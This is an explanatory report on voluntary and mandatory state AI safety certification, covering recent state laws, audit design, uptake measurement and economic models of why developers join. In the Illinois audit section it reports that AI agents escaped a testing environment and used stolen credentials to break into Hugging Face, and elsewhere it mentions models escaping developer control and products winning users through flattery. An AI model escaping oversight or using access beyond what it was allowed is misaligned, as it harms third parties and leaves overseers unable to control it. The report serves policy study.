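# Voluntary and mandatory participation in state AI safety certification: incentives and uptake

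## What makes an AI safety certification scheme voluntary or compulsory?

In an AI safety certification scheme, an outside body checks a company's AI, or how the company builds and manages it, against a written standard and formally states the result. Governments have begun to run such schemes or recognise private ones, but they disagree about whether companies must take part. California's SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up official recognition for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Much of the argument over certification concerns several other arrangements that fall between these two.

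Most of the vocabulary of certification comes from the testing of manufactured goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines an audit as gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets stated requirements. An audit may find that the requirements have not been met, and it may produce only a report. Certification is a formal statement by an independent third party that the requirements have been met. The same statement from the company itself, or from a consultant under its control, is only a declaration. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that the certifier is competent and impartial. In recent American state laws, "designating" an auditor serves much the same purpose, and the designated auditor is called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

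### One developer, start to finish

Before anyone can certify an AI developer, somebody has to define what counts as safe enough. A government, a trade association or even a certifier may do this, or the work can be split. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an advocates' handout for Minnesota legislators, proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and that independent verification organizations (IVOs) work out technical criteria for them. Connecticut leaves even more to the verifier in a pilot that begins in October 2027. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires each IVO applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and target levels for it.

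Next, an official body recognises an auditor. For example, Anda Bologa reports for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, that the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026 to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. ISO writes standards but does not inspect anyone. The official body recognises the auditor, not Tern. California's law also requires the state to publish a notice that it does not endorse any AI system.

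Tern then hires the auditor and usually pays it, though both California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor reads internal documents, interviews staff and may test the model. Audits vary greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of leading AI companies into four assurance levels, from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where it could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, current audits reach the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible.

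A scheme may produce a certificate with a stated scope, or only a report. The Illinois law leads to a report, which must describe any material departures from the law and the reasons for them. A certificate is closer to a passing grade, so it is easier for a buyer to use but carries less information.

A certificate can go out of date, so between full audits a certifier can repeat some of its checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Keeping certificates current is unusually hard for AI because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The auditor can also lose its status. California's agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an independent verification organization (IVO) for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false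 statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

### What a certificate covers

The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) applies the term "certification" to organisations, their personnel, their systems and their products. Tern's practical options are to certify the model, an application built on it, the company's management system, or compliance with a particular law. A certificate for one of these is weak evidence about the others.

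Suppose Tern's model passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The result applies only to that model with the safeguards it had when it was tested. It doesn't establish that a triage tool a hospital builds on the model ranks patients sensibly, or that Tern's servers are secure. Server security matters because a thief who copied the model might be able to remove the safeguards.

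A management-system certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and responds to problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold one. As Bologa points out, certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A company could follow an orderly process and still knowingly accept a large risk.

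The Illinois auditor will check a developer's compliance with the statute and with the developer's own published safety framework, in which the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that follows a lax framework could therefore receive a clean report. California's legislators at one point tried to distinguish legal compliance from a higher level of safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a draft in July that had a "minimum compliance standard" and, above it, an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond what the law requires, but the enacted text has no such tiers.

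Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of checking one part and treating the result as if it showed how risky the whole is. They want auditors to look at the entire company, partly because a model can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer has used it.

### Degrees of compulsion

ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal guarantee. Any force it has comes from the surrounding laws and contracts, so the same kind of check can be voluntary in one setting and compulsory in another. In Connecticut's pilot, AI companies choose whether to approach an IVO. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would require every large frontier developer to retain at least one licensed IVO, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two sponsors.

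So the thing to ask about any scheme is what happens to Tern if it declines. The possible answers run roughly from weak to strong:

1. No official reward. Tern loses nothing in law, though customers may prefer a certified supplier. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly a commercial credential of this kind.
2. A legal reward. Tern forgoes some protection. Connecticut's pilot gives verified companies evidentiary support in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes another reward in Connecticut's SB 5: a presumption that participants comply with consumer-protection and privacy law, plus at least ten days to fix a problem before the state takes action.
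3. A condition of a public contract or payment. Tern may stay out, but it cannot sell to that buyer or collect that money. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write audits into their purchasing rules, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defence.
4. One permitted way of meeting a binding duty. Tern has to meet the duty in any case, and following an official standard is the easier way to show that it has. Once the European Commission recognises a standard under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start from the assumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.
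5. A compulsory audit. Tern breaks the law if it refuses one. The Illinois law is of this kind, and nothing in its audit provisions makes the release of a model wait for a good report.
6. A licence needed before release. Tern may not put the model on the market until it passes. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, equates compulsory certification before release with licensing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed something close to it in June 2026. The California committee's analysis quotes Amodei's plan, modelled on aviation, for compulsory outside testing and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

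A certification scheme is voluntary if it relies on rewards or contract conditions, and compulsory if it imposes an audit duty or requires a licence. The European arrangement is a hybrid because the law requires a result but lets developers choose how to achieve it. These categories describe a scheme's legal form, which can differ from how much pressure it puts on developers. If a government were a developer's largest customer, a purchasing condition could put far more pressure on that developer than an audit duty backed by a small fine.

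A law can also compel someone other than the developer. Starting in 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors therefore have legal duties even where a developer such as Tern is free not to use one.

A mandatory scheme must define whom it covers. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of all AI systems, and noted concerns that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers. The state laws focus on large developers. Illinois defines a "large frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.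 In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would also vary its requirements with the developer's size, according to its sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### Three choices inside one scheme

Calling a scheme "compulsory" doesn't specify what a company has to do. A law can require the company to be audited, to meet the standard or to publish the result, and it can require any one of these without the others.

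California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety framework, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. An earlier version of the bill did, according to the committee's analysis. Illinois adopted a similar framework requirement and added an annual audit and the publication of a redacted report. Two California bills on companion chatbots, as they stood in July 2026, would require annual audits and allow the Attorney General to pass selected findings to other agencies or to prosecutors, but would not give the public a general right to read them.

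A legislature could also require the audit and its publication without setting a minimum level of safety. Tern would then have to disclose how it performs, and customers, insurers and courts would decide how much that mattered. If publication is optional, a company that does badly can withhold its report, and outsiders will mostly see good results.

### Counting who takes part

Uptake is the share of eligible companies, or of the risk they create, that a scheme covers. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose, using invented figures, that six of 60 eligible developers join. Uptake by number of companies is then 10%. If those six account for 80% of the computing power used to train frontier models, uptake by computing power is 80%. If they are small firms, it might be 1%.

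Computing power is the better guide if danger grows with it, which is at best roughly true. Uptake also depends on who counts as eligible. If a law covers only eight large developers, and the six that joined are all among them, uptake is 75%.

Companies that join a voluntary scheme do not always meet its standard. Suppose six of 60 eligible companies join. Perhaps four pass the audit, and one of those later loses its certificate after changing its model. That leaves three companies that meet the standard, which is half of the joiners and 5% of those eligible. A mandate has the same problem. It would cover all 60 on paper, but perhaps 45 would undergo the audit and 30 would meet the standard. A fair comparison of the two schemes uses the 3 and 30 companies that meet the standard, because the totals of 6 and 60 show only how many agreed or were required to take part.

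Participation is even harder to count because a listed company's certificate may cover only part of its business. AWS, Google and Microsoft, for instance, hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations.

### Why AI makes the choice hard

Very few companies build the most capable models, so if one declines to join a voluntary scheme, a large share of the risk can fall outside it. In a mandatory scheme, a badly drafted requirement can affect most of these companies at once.

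The worst harms would also fall on people who never bought the product. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, for instance because a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. A business choosing between AI suppliers has little reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers. Customer demand for certificates is therefore likely to be weakest where the potential harm is greatest, which is a reason to consider making certification compulsory.

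A legislature that makes certification compulsory today would be enforcing checks of unproven reliability, which is a reason to hesitate. Trade groups that opposed AB 1405 described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in that conclusion, but supporters of auditing concede much of the point. Brundage and colleagues, for example, judge that the two most thorough kinds of audit are not yet achievable. But delaying a mandate could also hold back investment in certification. The Certification Working Group found in 2024 that certifiers and developers invest in certification only when they expect enough demand to repay them, and a legal duty is one of the surer ways to create that demand.

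## Why would a company join a scheme it is free to ignore?

A company joins a voluntary scheme when it expects to gain more than it spends. For AI safety certification, the condition is roughly:

*extra sales + legal protection + access to contracts + avoided regulation > preparation + audit fees + disclosure + delay*

In an example with invented figures, a certificate would bring Tern, an imaginary developer of large AI models, $3 million in profit on extra sales, $2 million from public contracts and $1 million in expected legal savings. Preparing for the audit would cost $2 million, and the auditor would charge $1 million. Rivals would learn something from the published report, which would cost Tern $1.5 million, and delaying a release by a few weeks would cost $3 million. The total cost of $7.5 million exceeds the $6 million gain, so Tern stays out. If joining also made a burdensome law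 less likely, and Tern valued that at $2 million, it would join.

These amounts vary between companies, which affects who joins. Preparation costs least for a developer that already does most of what the standard requires, so the easiest companies to recruit are often the ones the scheme will change least. Large companies also have more reason to join, because sales gains grow with revenue while many of the costs do not.

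*A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) lists similar gains for companies that make voluntary agreements with environmental regulators: a lighter regulatory burden, a head start in new skills and a better reputation with customers. A regulator can add to these gains, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did by offering members of its Performance Track programme less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam, 2008).

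### How hidden quality can push companies to certify

The gain in sales from a certificate depends on what buyers believe about companies without one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would pay one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5 in quality and are worth 0.75 to buyers, so nobody buys. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

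Sellers also have less incentive to improve quality when buyers cannot observe it. Akerlof pointed out that buyers then judge each product by the group's average, so the reward for a better product goes mainly to the group as a whole. If five AI developers all sell at a price equal to their average safety, a developer that improves by one unit raises that price by only 0.2.

Sellers can have a reason to disclose quality voluntarily when buyers can verify what they say. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore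 does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a different model. Economists call this result "unravelling" because the best seller discloses, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on down. Grossman's version applies even to a single seller, which matters for frontier AI because few companies build the most capable models.

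Both results assume disclosure is free. With a fee, unravelling stops partway. Suppose five developers have safety qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A certificate reveals a developer's exact quality, and buyers pay a price equal to that quality for a certified product. For an uncertified product, they pay a price equal to the average quality of all uncertified developers.

| Best developer still uncertified | Price without a certificate | Gain from certifying, before the fee | Certifies at a fee of 0.4? | Certifies at a fee of 1.2? |
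|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | No | No |

All five developers initially sell at the average price of 3. Developer 5 can sell at 5 by certifying, a gain of 2 before the fee, so it certifies whether the fee is 0.4 or 1.2. The other four then sell at 2.5, and developer 4 certifies at either fee because it gains 1.5. The price for the remaining three falls to 2, so developer 3 would gain 1 by certifying. That covers the lower fee but not the higher one, so at the higher fee only developers 4 and 5 certify. At the lower fee, developer 3 certifies, and then developer 2 does too, for a gain of 0.5. Developer 1 has nothing to gain from certifying, but buyers can work out its quality anyway because it is the only one left uncertified.

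The five developers' prices add up to 15 in every case, so certification only moves money from weaker developers to stronger ones, and the fees leave developers as a group worse off. Society gains only if buyers use the information to choose better or if developers respond by becoming safer. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that costly certification can even lower overall welfare, because it reduces the average quality of uncertified products and can push some good producers out of the market. In the example, developer 3's price falls from 3 to 2 once the top two certify, although its product is the same. In a review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) cite a related result that forcing all companies to disclose is wasteful if cost is the only reason they stay silent.

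### When buyers do not bear the harm or cannot read the certificate

The example assumes that buyers value safety in full. If the harm would mostly fall on other people, buyers might pay for only a tenth of the safety benefit. Developer 5's gain from certifying then drops from 2 to 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 fee, and nobody certifies. At that fee, buyers must value more than a fifth of the benefit for the best developer to certify, and more than four-fifths for all four to do so.

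The prospect of more sales gives companies very little reason to seek certificates about catastrophic risk. It should matter more to a company that sells diagnostic tools to hospitals, because a hospital bears some of the cost of a tool's errors. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that certification may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough, and that in other sectors the surrounding market and policy conditions made certificates effective.

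Parents choosing a chatbot for a child are a more promising audience. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, proposes voluntary AI ratings like those for films, with categories such as "child-safe". It predicts that participating developers would earn more as parents look for reliable products. This is only a prediction, but the theory supports it because parents care about harm to their own children.

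Buyers who can't understand a certificate weaken the incentive in much the same way. Suppose half of buyers ignore certificates and pay 3 for every product. Each developer's gain from certifying is then half what the table shows. At a fee of 0.4, the top three developers certify instead of the top four, and none do if nine-tenths of buyers ignore certificates.

AI safety is also hard to explain. Grossman restricted his result to facts that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted them with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could easily verify it. Much of what developers say about safety has the same problem. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies this theory to AI. It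 argues that when products are easy to substitute, developers can gain more users through cues such as fluency, confidence and flattery than through disclosures that users can check.

Even a careful buyer may see only the results a seller chose to report. Milgrom considered a seller with many pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only a few, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer that ran 40 safety tests could publish only its best five. Milgrom's buyer correctly assumes that every missing result is no better than the worst one reported, but still learns less than full disclosure would reveal. A certifier that fixes the list of tests in advance prevents the developer from choosing which results to show.

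Dranove and Jin give further reasons why companies may not disclose. A company with a good score today may fear having to publish a worse one later, which is a concern for developers that change their models every few months. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to publicise long-term harms, even if their own brand was less harmful, because doing so would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. For the same reason, a developer with unusually good safeguards might hesitate to explain what they protect against.

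### The threat of a law

A company may join to avoid a more burdensome mandate, even if no customer cares about the certificate. Segerson and Miceli modelled a polluter that negotiates with a regulator while legislation is possible, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Suppose a company sees a 30% chance of a mandate that would cost it $20 million. Its expected cost of doing nothing is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. It will therefore accept a voluntary burden of up to $6 million, provided that joining removes the threat and that it cares only about expected cost. If joining only reduces the chance of a mandate to 20%, it is worth only $2 million.

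For a single company, Segerson and Miceli find that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. One reason is that the first safety measures are usually the cheapest. If cost rises with the square of the safety achieved, $6 million buys about 55% of the safety that the $20 million mandate would deliver. A regulator that waited for the legislature would get only 30% on average, which Tern could provide for $1.8 million. Any deal between $1.8 million and $6 million leaves both better off, and bargaining determines the amount. Raising the chance of a law to 60% moves the range to between $7.2 million and $12 million. Voluntary effort therefore generally rises with the threat of a law, and if that threat is weak, a scheme can have full participation but deliver little safety.

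Segerson and Miceli take the probability of legislation as given. In practice companies try to influence the legislature, and a promise to a regulator is often unenforceable. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, adds both complications. In his model the only punishment for breaking the promise is that the regulator asks for a law later, and the company can lobby to soften that law. The company complies only if

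*cost of keeping the promise ≤ discount factor × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying)*

The discount factor measures how much the company cares about future costs. If the law would cost Tern $20 million, lobbying would cost $2 million, and Tern counts a future dollar as 70 cents today, it will keep a promise costing up to $15.4 million. It might sign a more expensive promise to postpone the law, with no intention of keeping it.

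Lobbying weakens the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant finds that agreements do better than legislation in two situations. In one, legislators resist lobbying and the company cares about the future, so the prospect of a strict law makes it keep its promise. In the other, the company is short-sighted, but legislators yield so easily to lobbying that the diluted law would achieve less than even a poorly enforced agreement.

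### Free-riding on an industry's promise

Threats usually apply to a whole industry, so a company can benefit from its rivals' good behaviour without sharing the costs. Delmas and Keller (2005) call this free-riding and warn that it can destroy a voluntary programme's credibility.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates the problem with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not meet that target voluntarily. Each firm cuts two units if both take part, but if only one does, it has to cut all four.

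| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | Each earns $96 | Firm 1 earns $84, firm 2 earns $100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | Firm 1 earns $100, firm 2 earns $84 | Each earns $64 after tax |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 does better by staying out. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 does better by making all four cuts itself, because it then earns $84 instead of the $64 it would earn under the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm joins and the other free-rides. The regulator still meets its target, but less efficiently, because one firm makes four increasingly expensive cuts that two firms could have shared.

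A stricter target makes the arrangement fragile. When the regulator wants emissions of 12 units, a company that joins alone earns $36, the same as under the tax that would then apply, so mutual refusal also becomes a stable outcome.

Free-riding looks more dangerous for AI than for this kind of pollution. One factory's extra cuts can make up for another's missing ones because only the total matters, but a developer's extra security on its own model doesn't make a rival's unsecured model any safer. Partial participation could still prevent a law, which would leave the riskiest developer outside the scheme and unregulated.

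### When the wrong companies join

In the five-developer example, the safest companies certify first because the certifier measures quality perfectly. With a weak check, the order can reverse.

Suppose any developer can pass, the fee is 0.4, and buyers at first believe that a certificate means a quality of 4. Developers 4 and 5 are already well known, and buyers pay them 4 and 5 without a certificate. The other three are unknown and sell at their average of 2. Each of them can gain 1.6 after the fee by getting certified, while the two safest gain nothing. The certified group then has an average quality of 2. Once buyers discover this, the certificate adds nothing to the price, and a good developer may not want to be seen with one. This is adverse selection. According to an insurance textbook that Akerlof quotes, it is possible whenever people have "freedom to buy or not to buy", and a voluntary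 scheme gives companies that freedom.

AI certifiers will make mistakes even if they are honest. *Delegation Rights* (2026) includes a formal model of this for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. In the model, the developer's investment lowers the agent's true risk, but the certifier observes that risk with a random error. The certifier therefore has to apply a stricter limit to be confident that an approved agent meets the intended one. In an invented example where the limit is 5 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an agent needs a true risk of about 3.7 or lower to have a 90% chance of passing.

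In the same model, investing in safety always improves the chance of a certificate, but the size of the improvement depends on how far the agent is from the limit. If errors follow a bell curve, the incentive is strongest for developers whose agents are close to the limit. A developer with a very dangerous agent gains little from a modest improvement because the agent would probably still fail, while an agent far inside the limit would pass anyway.

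Certification errors also give developers a reason to try again after failing. An agent with a true risk of 6 has about a 16% chance of appearing to be under 5. If its developer can try three certifiers with independent errors and keep any failures secret, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that competition between certifiers can encourage this kind of shopping, particularly when outsiders cannot see applications. *Delegation Rights* concludes that noisy certification needs to be followed by monitoring, liability and rules for suspension. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers could also be incompetent or captured by the companies they assess, and cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, as a notable case.

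### A model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines the pressure on a developer that fears losing a race, which the models above leave out. In its model, two developers race towards a large prize, and in every round each chooses to be careful or careless. Being careful costs money and is slower. The two share a small market income in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes the prize. If a careless developer wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

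In the paper's main example, the race takes 100 careful rounds, the prize is 10,000, being careful costs 1 a round, the market pays 4 a round, and careless developers move one and a half times as fast. With a 60% chance of disaster, the formulas give these average payoffs per round to the developer choosing the row:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 51 | 0.6 |
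| **Careless** | 61 | 31 |

At this speed advantage, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, two developers would both be better off if both were careful, but each does better by being careless whatever the other does. Above that range, careful behaviour spreads without any rule. Below it, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, and the paper treats carelessness as the socially desirable outcome.

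Han and colleagues then let developers commit, before the race starts, to being careful. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, but one that commits and then cheats loses speed. The sanction comes either from the rival, which may also slow itself down by imposing it, or from an outside institution. To see which behaviour lasts, the researchers simulate a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

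Commitments with sanctions did better than no rules when the risk was in the middle range, because they made careful behaviour more common. They also did better than punishing all carelessness when the risk was low and sanctions were cheap and powerful, because blanket punishment suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial in the model, while commitments let developers opt out. The same was true at middle risk when sanctions were costly to impose, because blanket punishment left a lot of carelessness in place and commitments reduced it. At high risk the approaches gave similar results. Weaker sanctions from an institution produced smaller improvements.

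The result depends on committed developers becoming careless too when a rival refuses to commit. In the 60% example, the refuser then earns 31 instead of 61, so it has a reason to commit. Ordinary certification does not work this way, and a certified developer that stayed careful against a careless rival would earn 0.6 a round while the rival earned 61.

More seriously, the payoffs leave out everyone except the racers. With a 10% chance of disaster, two careless developers earn about 69 each per round and two careful ones earn 51, so carelessness ranks higher in the model. If each race carries a 10% chance of one disaster, harm to outsiders of about two and a half times the prize would reverse that ranking. The catastrophes that AI safety laws describe could easily be that large. The model is therefore a good argument for sanctioning companies that break their safety commitments, but a much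 weaker one for letting dangerous developers opt out.

### Testing the theory

Researchers can test several of these predictions once enough companies have had the chance to join. If certifiers check well, companies that join should already be safer than those that don't. If the checks are weak, the difference should shrink or reverse. Testing this requires a measure of safety that covers both groups and that companies cannot adjust. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) faced the same problem with pollution. Because earlier research had found a strategic bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions, they used toxic-emissions data that companies were legally required to report. For AI, researchers could use compulsory incident reports or identical outside tests of every developer's models. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers a longer record of who joins.

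A subsidy for audit fees would test the unravelling model, which implies that new joiners would come from just below the previous cut-off. Comparing sectors would test the prediction about buyers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that demand for certificates will vary, and suggests that it could be high in government and in regulated areas such as health. The argument that buyers undervalue harm to strangers would look wrong if many developers paid for stringent certificates about catastrophic risk without a legal reward, a contract at stake or a law in prospect.

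The threat model predicts that companies will join as a mandate becomes more likely and lose interest when a bill dies. Some evidence from outside AI supports this. *What Drives Participation in State Voluntary Cleanup Programs?* (2010) found that Oregon's public list of sites with confirmed contamination pushed owners into the state's voluntary clean-up programme, and that the programme attracted significantly contaminated sites. The paper attributes this to regulatory pressure. But a public list also warns potential buyers, so the threat of regulation may not be the whole explanation.

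The race model is harder to test because nobody knows the probability of disaster in a real AI race, but its account of behaviour is easier to check. Developers that have made safety commitments are acting as the model assumes if they weaken their safeguards when a rival refuses to make any. If they keep their safeguards, something other than the prize is motivating them.

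## What does a legal duty to be audited change?

Under a mandate, a developer that declines an audit breaks the law instead of just giving up the benefits of a voluntary scheme, so its choice depends on the consequences of breaking the law. Illinois became the first American state to impose such a mandate on frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper, describes the Act as the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits. No audit is due before 2028, so any account of the Act's effects is still a prediction.

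### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If Tern first earns more than $500 million in 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029, and its duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

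An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but it may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

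Several law firms describe the audit as covering the whole Act. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed is narrower: it asks for an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework on ten topics, such as danger thresholds and the security of unreleased models, and follow it;
- publish a transparency report with each new model;
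- regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, outside the required audit.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor discloses its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a clean report does not certify that a model is safe.

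In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an open-source AI repository, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). If the audit duty had already applied, an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The auditor could have reported substantial compliance even if those procedures were inadequate, as long as OpenAI had followed them.

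Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

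### When complying is the cheaper choice

A company that cares only about money will comply if

*cost of complying < chance of detection × (fine + reputational loss + other legal losses)*

The Illinois fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A first violation costs up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. For a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The percentages are much lower for a leading developer. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which works out to about $3 million every 23 minutes.

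A developer that refused the audit outright would almost certainly be detected, because the report is supposed to be on its website. In the earlier invented example, preparation, audit fees and disclosure to rivals would cost Tern $4.5 million. Illinois does not make a release wait for the audit, so delay would add nothing to that cost. A first fine of $1 million would not persuade Tern to comply. The Act does not explain how to count violations, but the Attorney General might count the missing audit, summary, public report and copy for the state as four, which could bring the maximum to $10 million.

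Even so, open refusal seems unlikely. A well-known developer that defied a safety law would worry its customers and investors and give legislators a good reason to pass a harsher one.

Quietly breaking a promise is more tempting. Suppose Tern's framework commits it to a safeguard that costs $5 million a year, and being caught without it would cost $1 million in fines and $20 million in lost business and lawsuits. If nobody audits Tern, the chance of detection might be 10%. The expected loss is then $2.1 million, so Tern drops the safeguard. If an auditor raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss rises to $12.6 million and Tern keeps the safeguard. Nearly all of that loss comes from lost business and lawsuits. With the fine alone, the expected loss would be only $0.6 million even with the auditor, and Tern would still drop the safeguard.

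Redactions could weaken that punishment by hiding the finding from customers. Lawsuits may partly make up for this. The Act does not let private citizens sue over violations, but they keep their existing rights. Cooley, another law firm, warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations or litigation. That risk also gives a developer a reason to prefer an auditor who words findings gently.

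Some promises cost far more to keep than Tern's safeguard. If a company of Anthropic's size had to delay a release by a month to honour its framework, and lost 1% of that month's revenue as a result, the delay would cost it about $57 million, or 19 times the largest fine for a single violation.

### California and New York without the audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both laws make it an offence to break the framework, but the law firm Akerman observes that neither state has a clear way to check whether a developer is following its framework.

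| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
| Developer must publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
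| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duties that a developer can meet by following equivalent federal rules | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if the federal rules also require audits |

All three laws require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in California and New York, developers only have to describe their own policy. A developer could meet this requirement with very little outside scrutiny.

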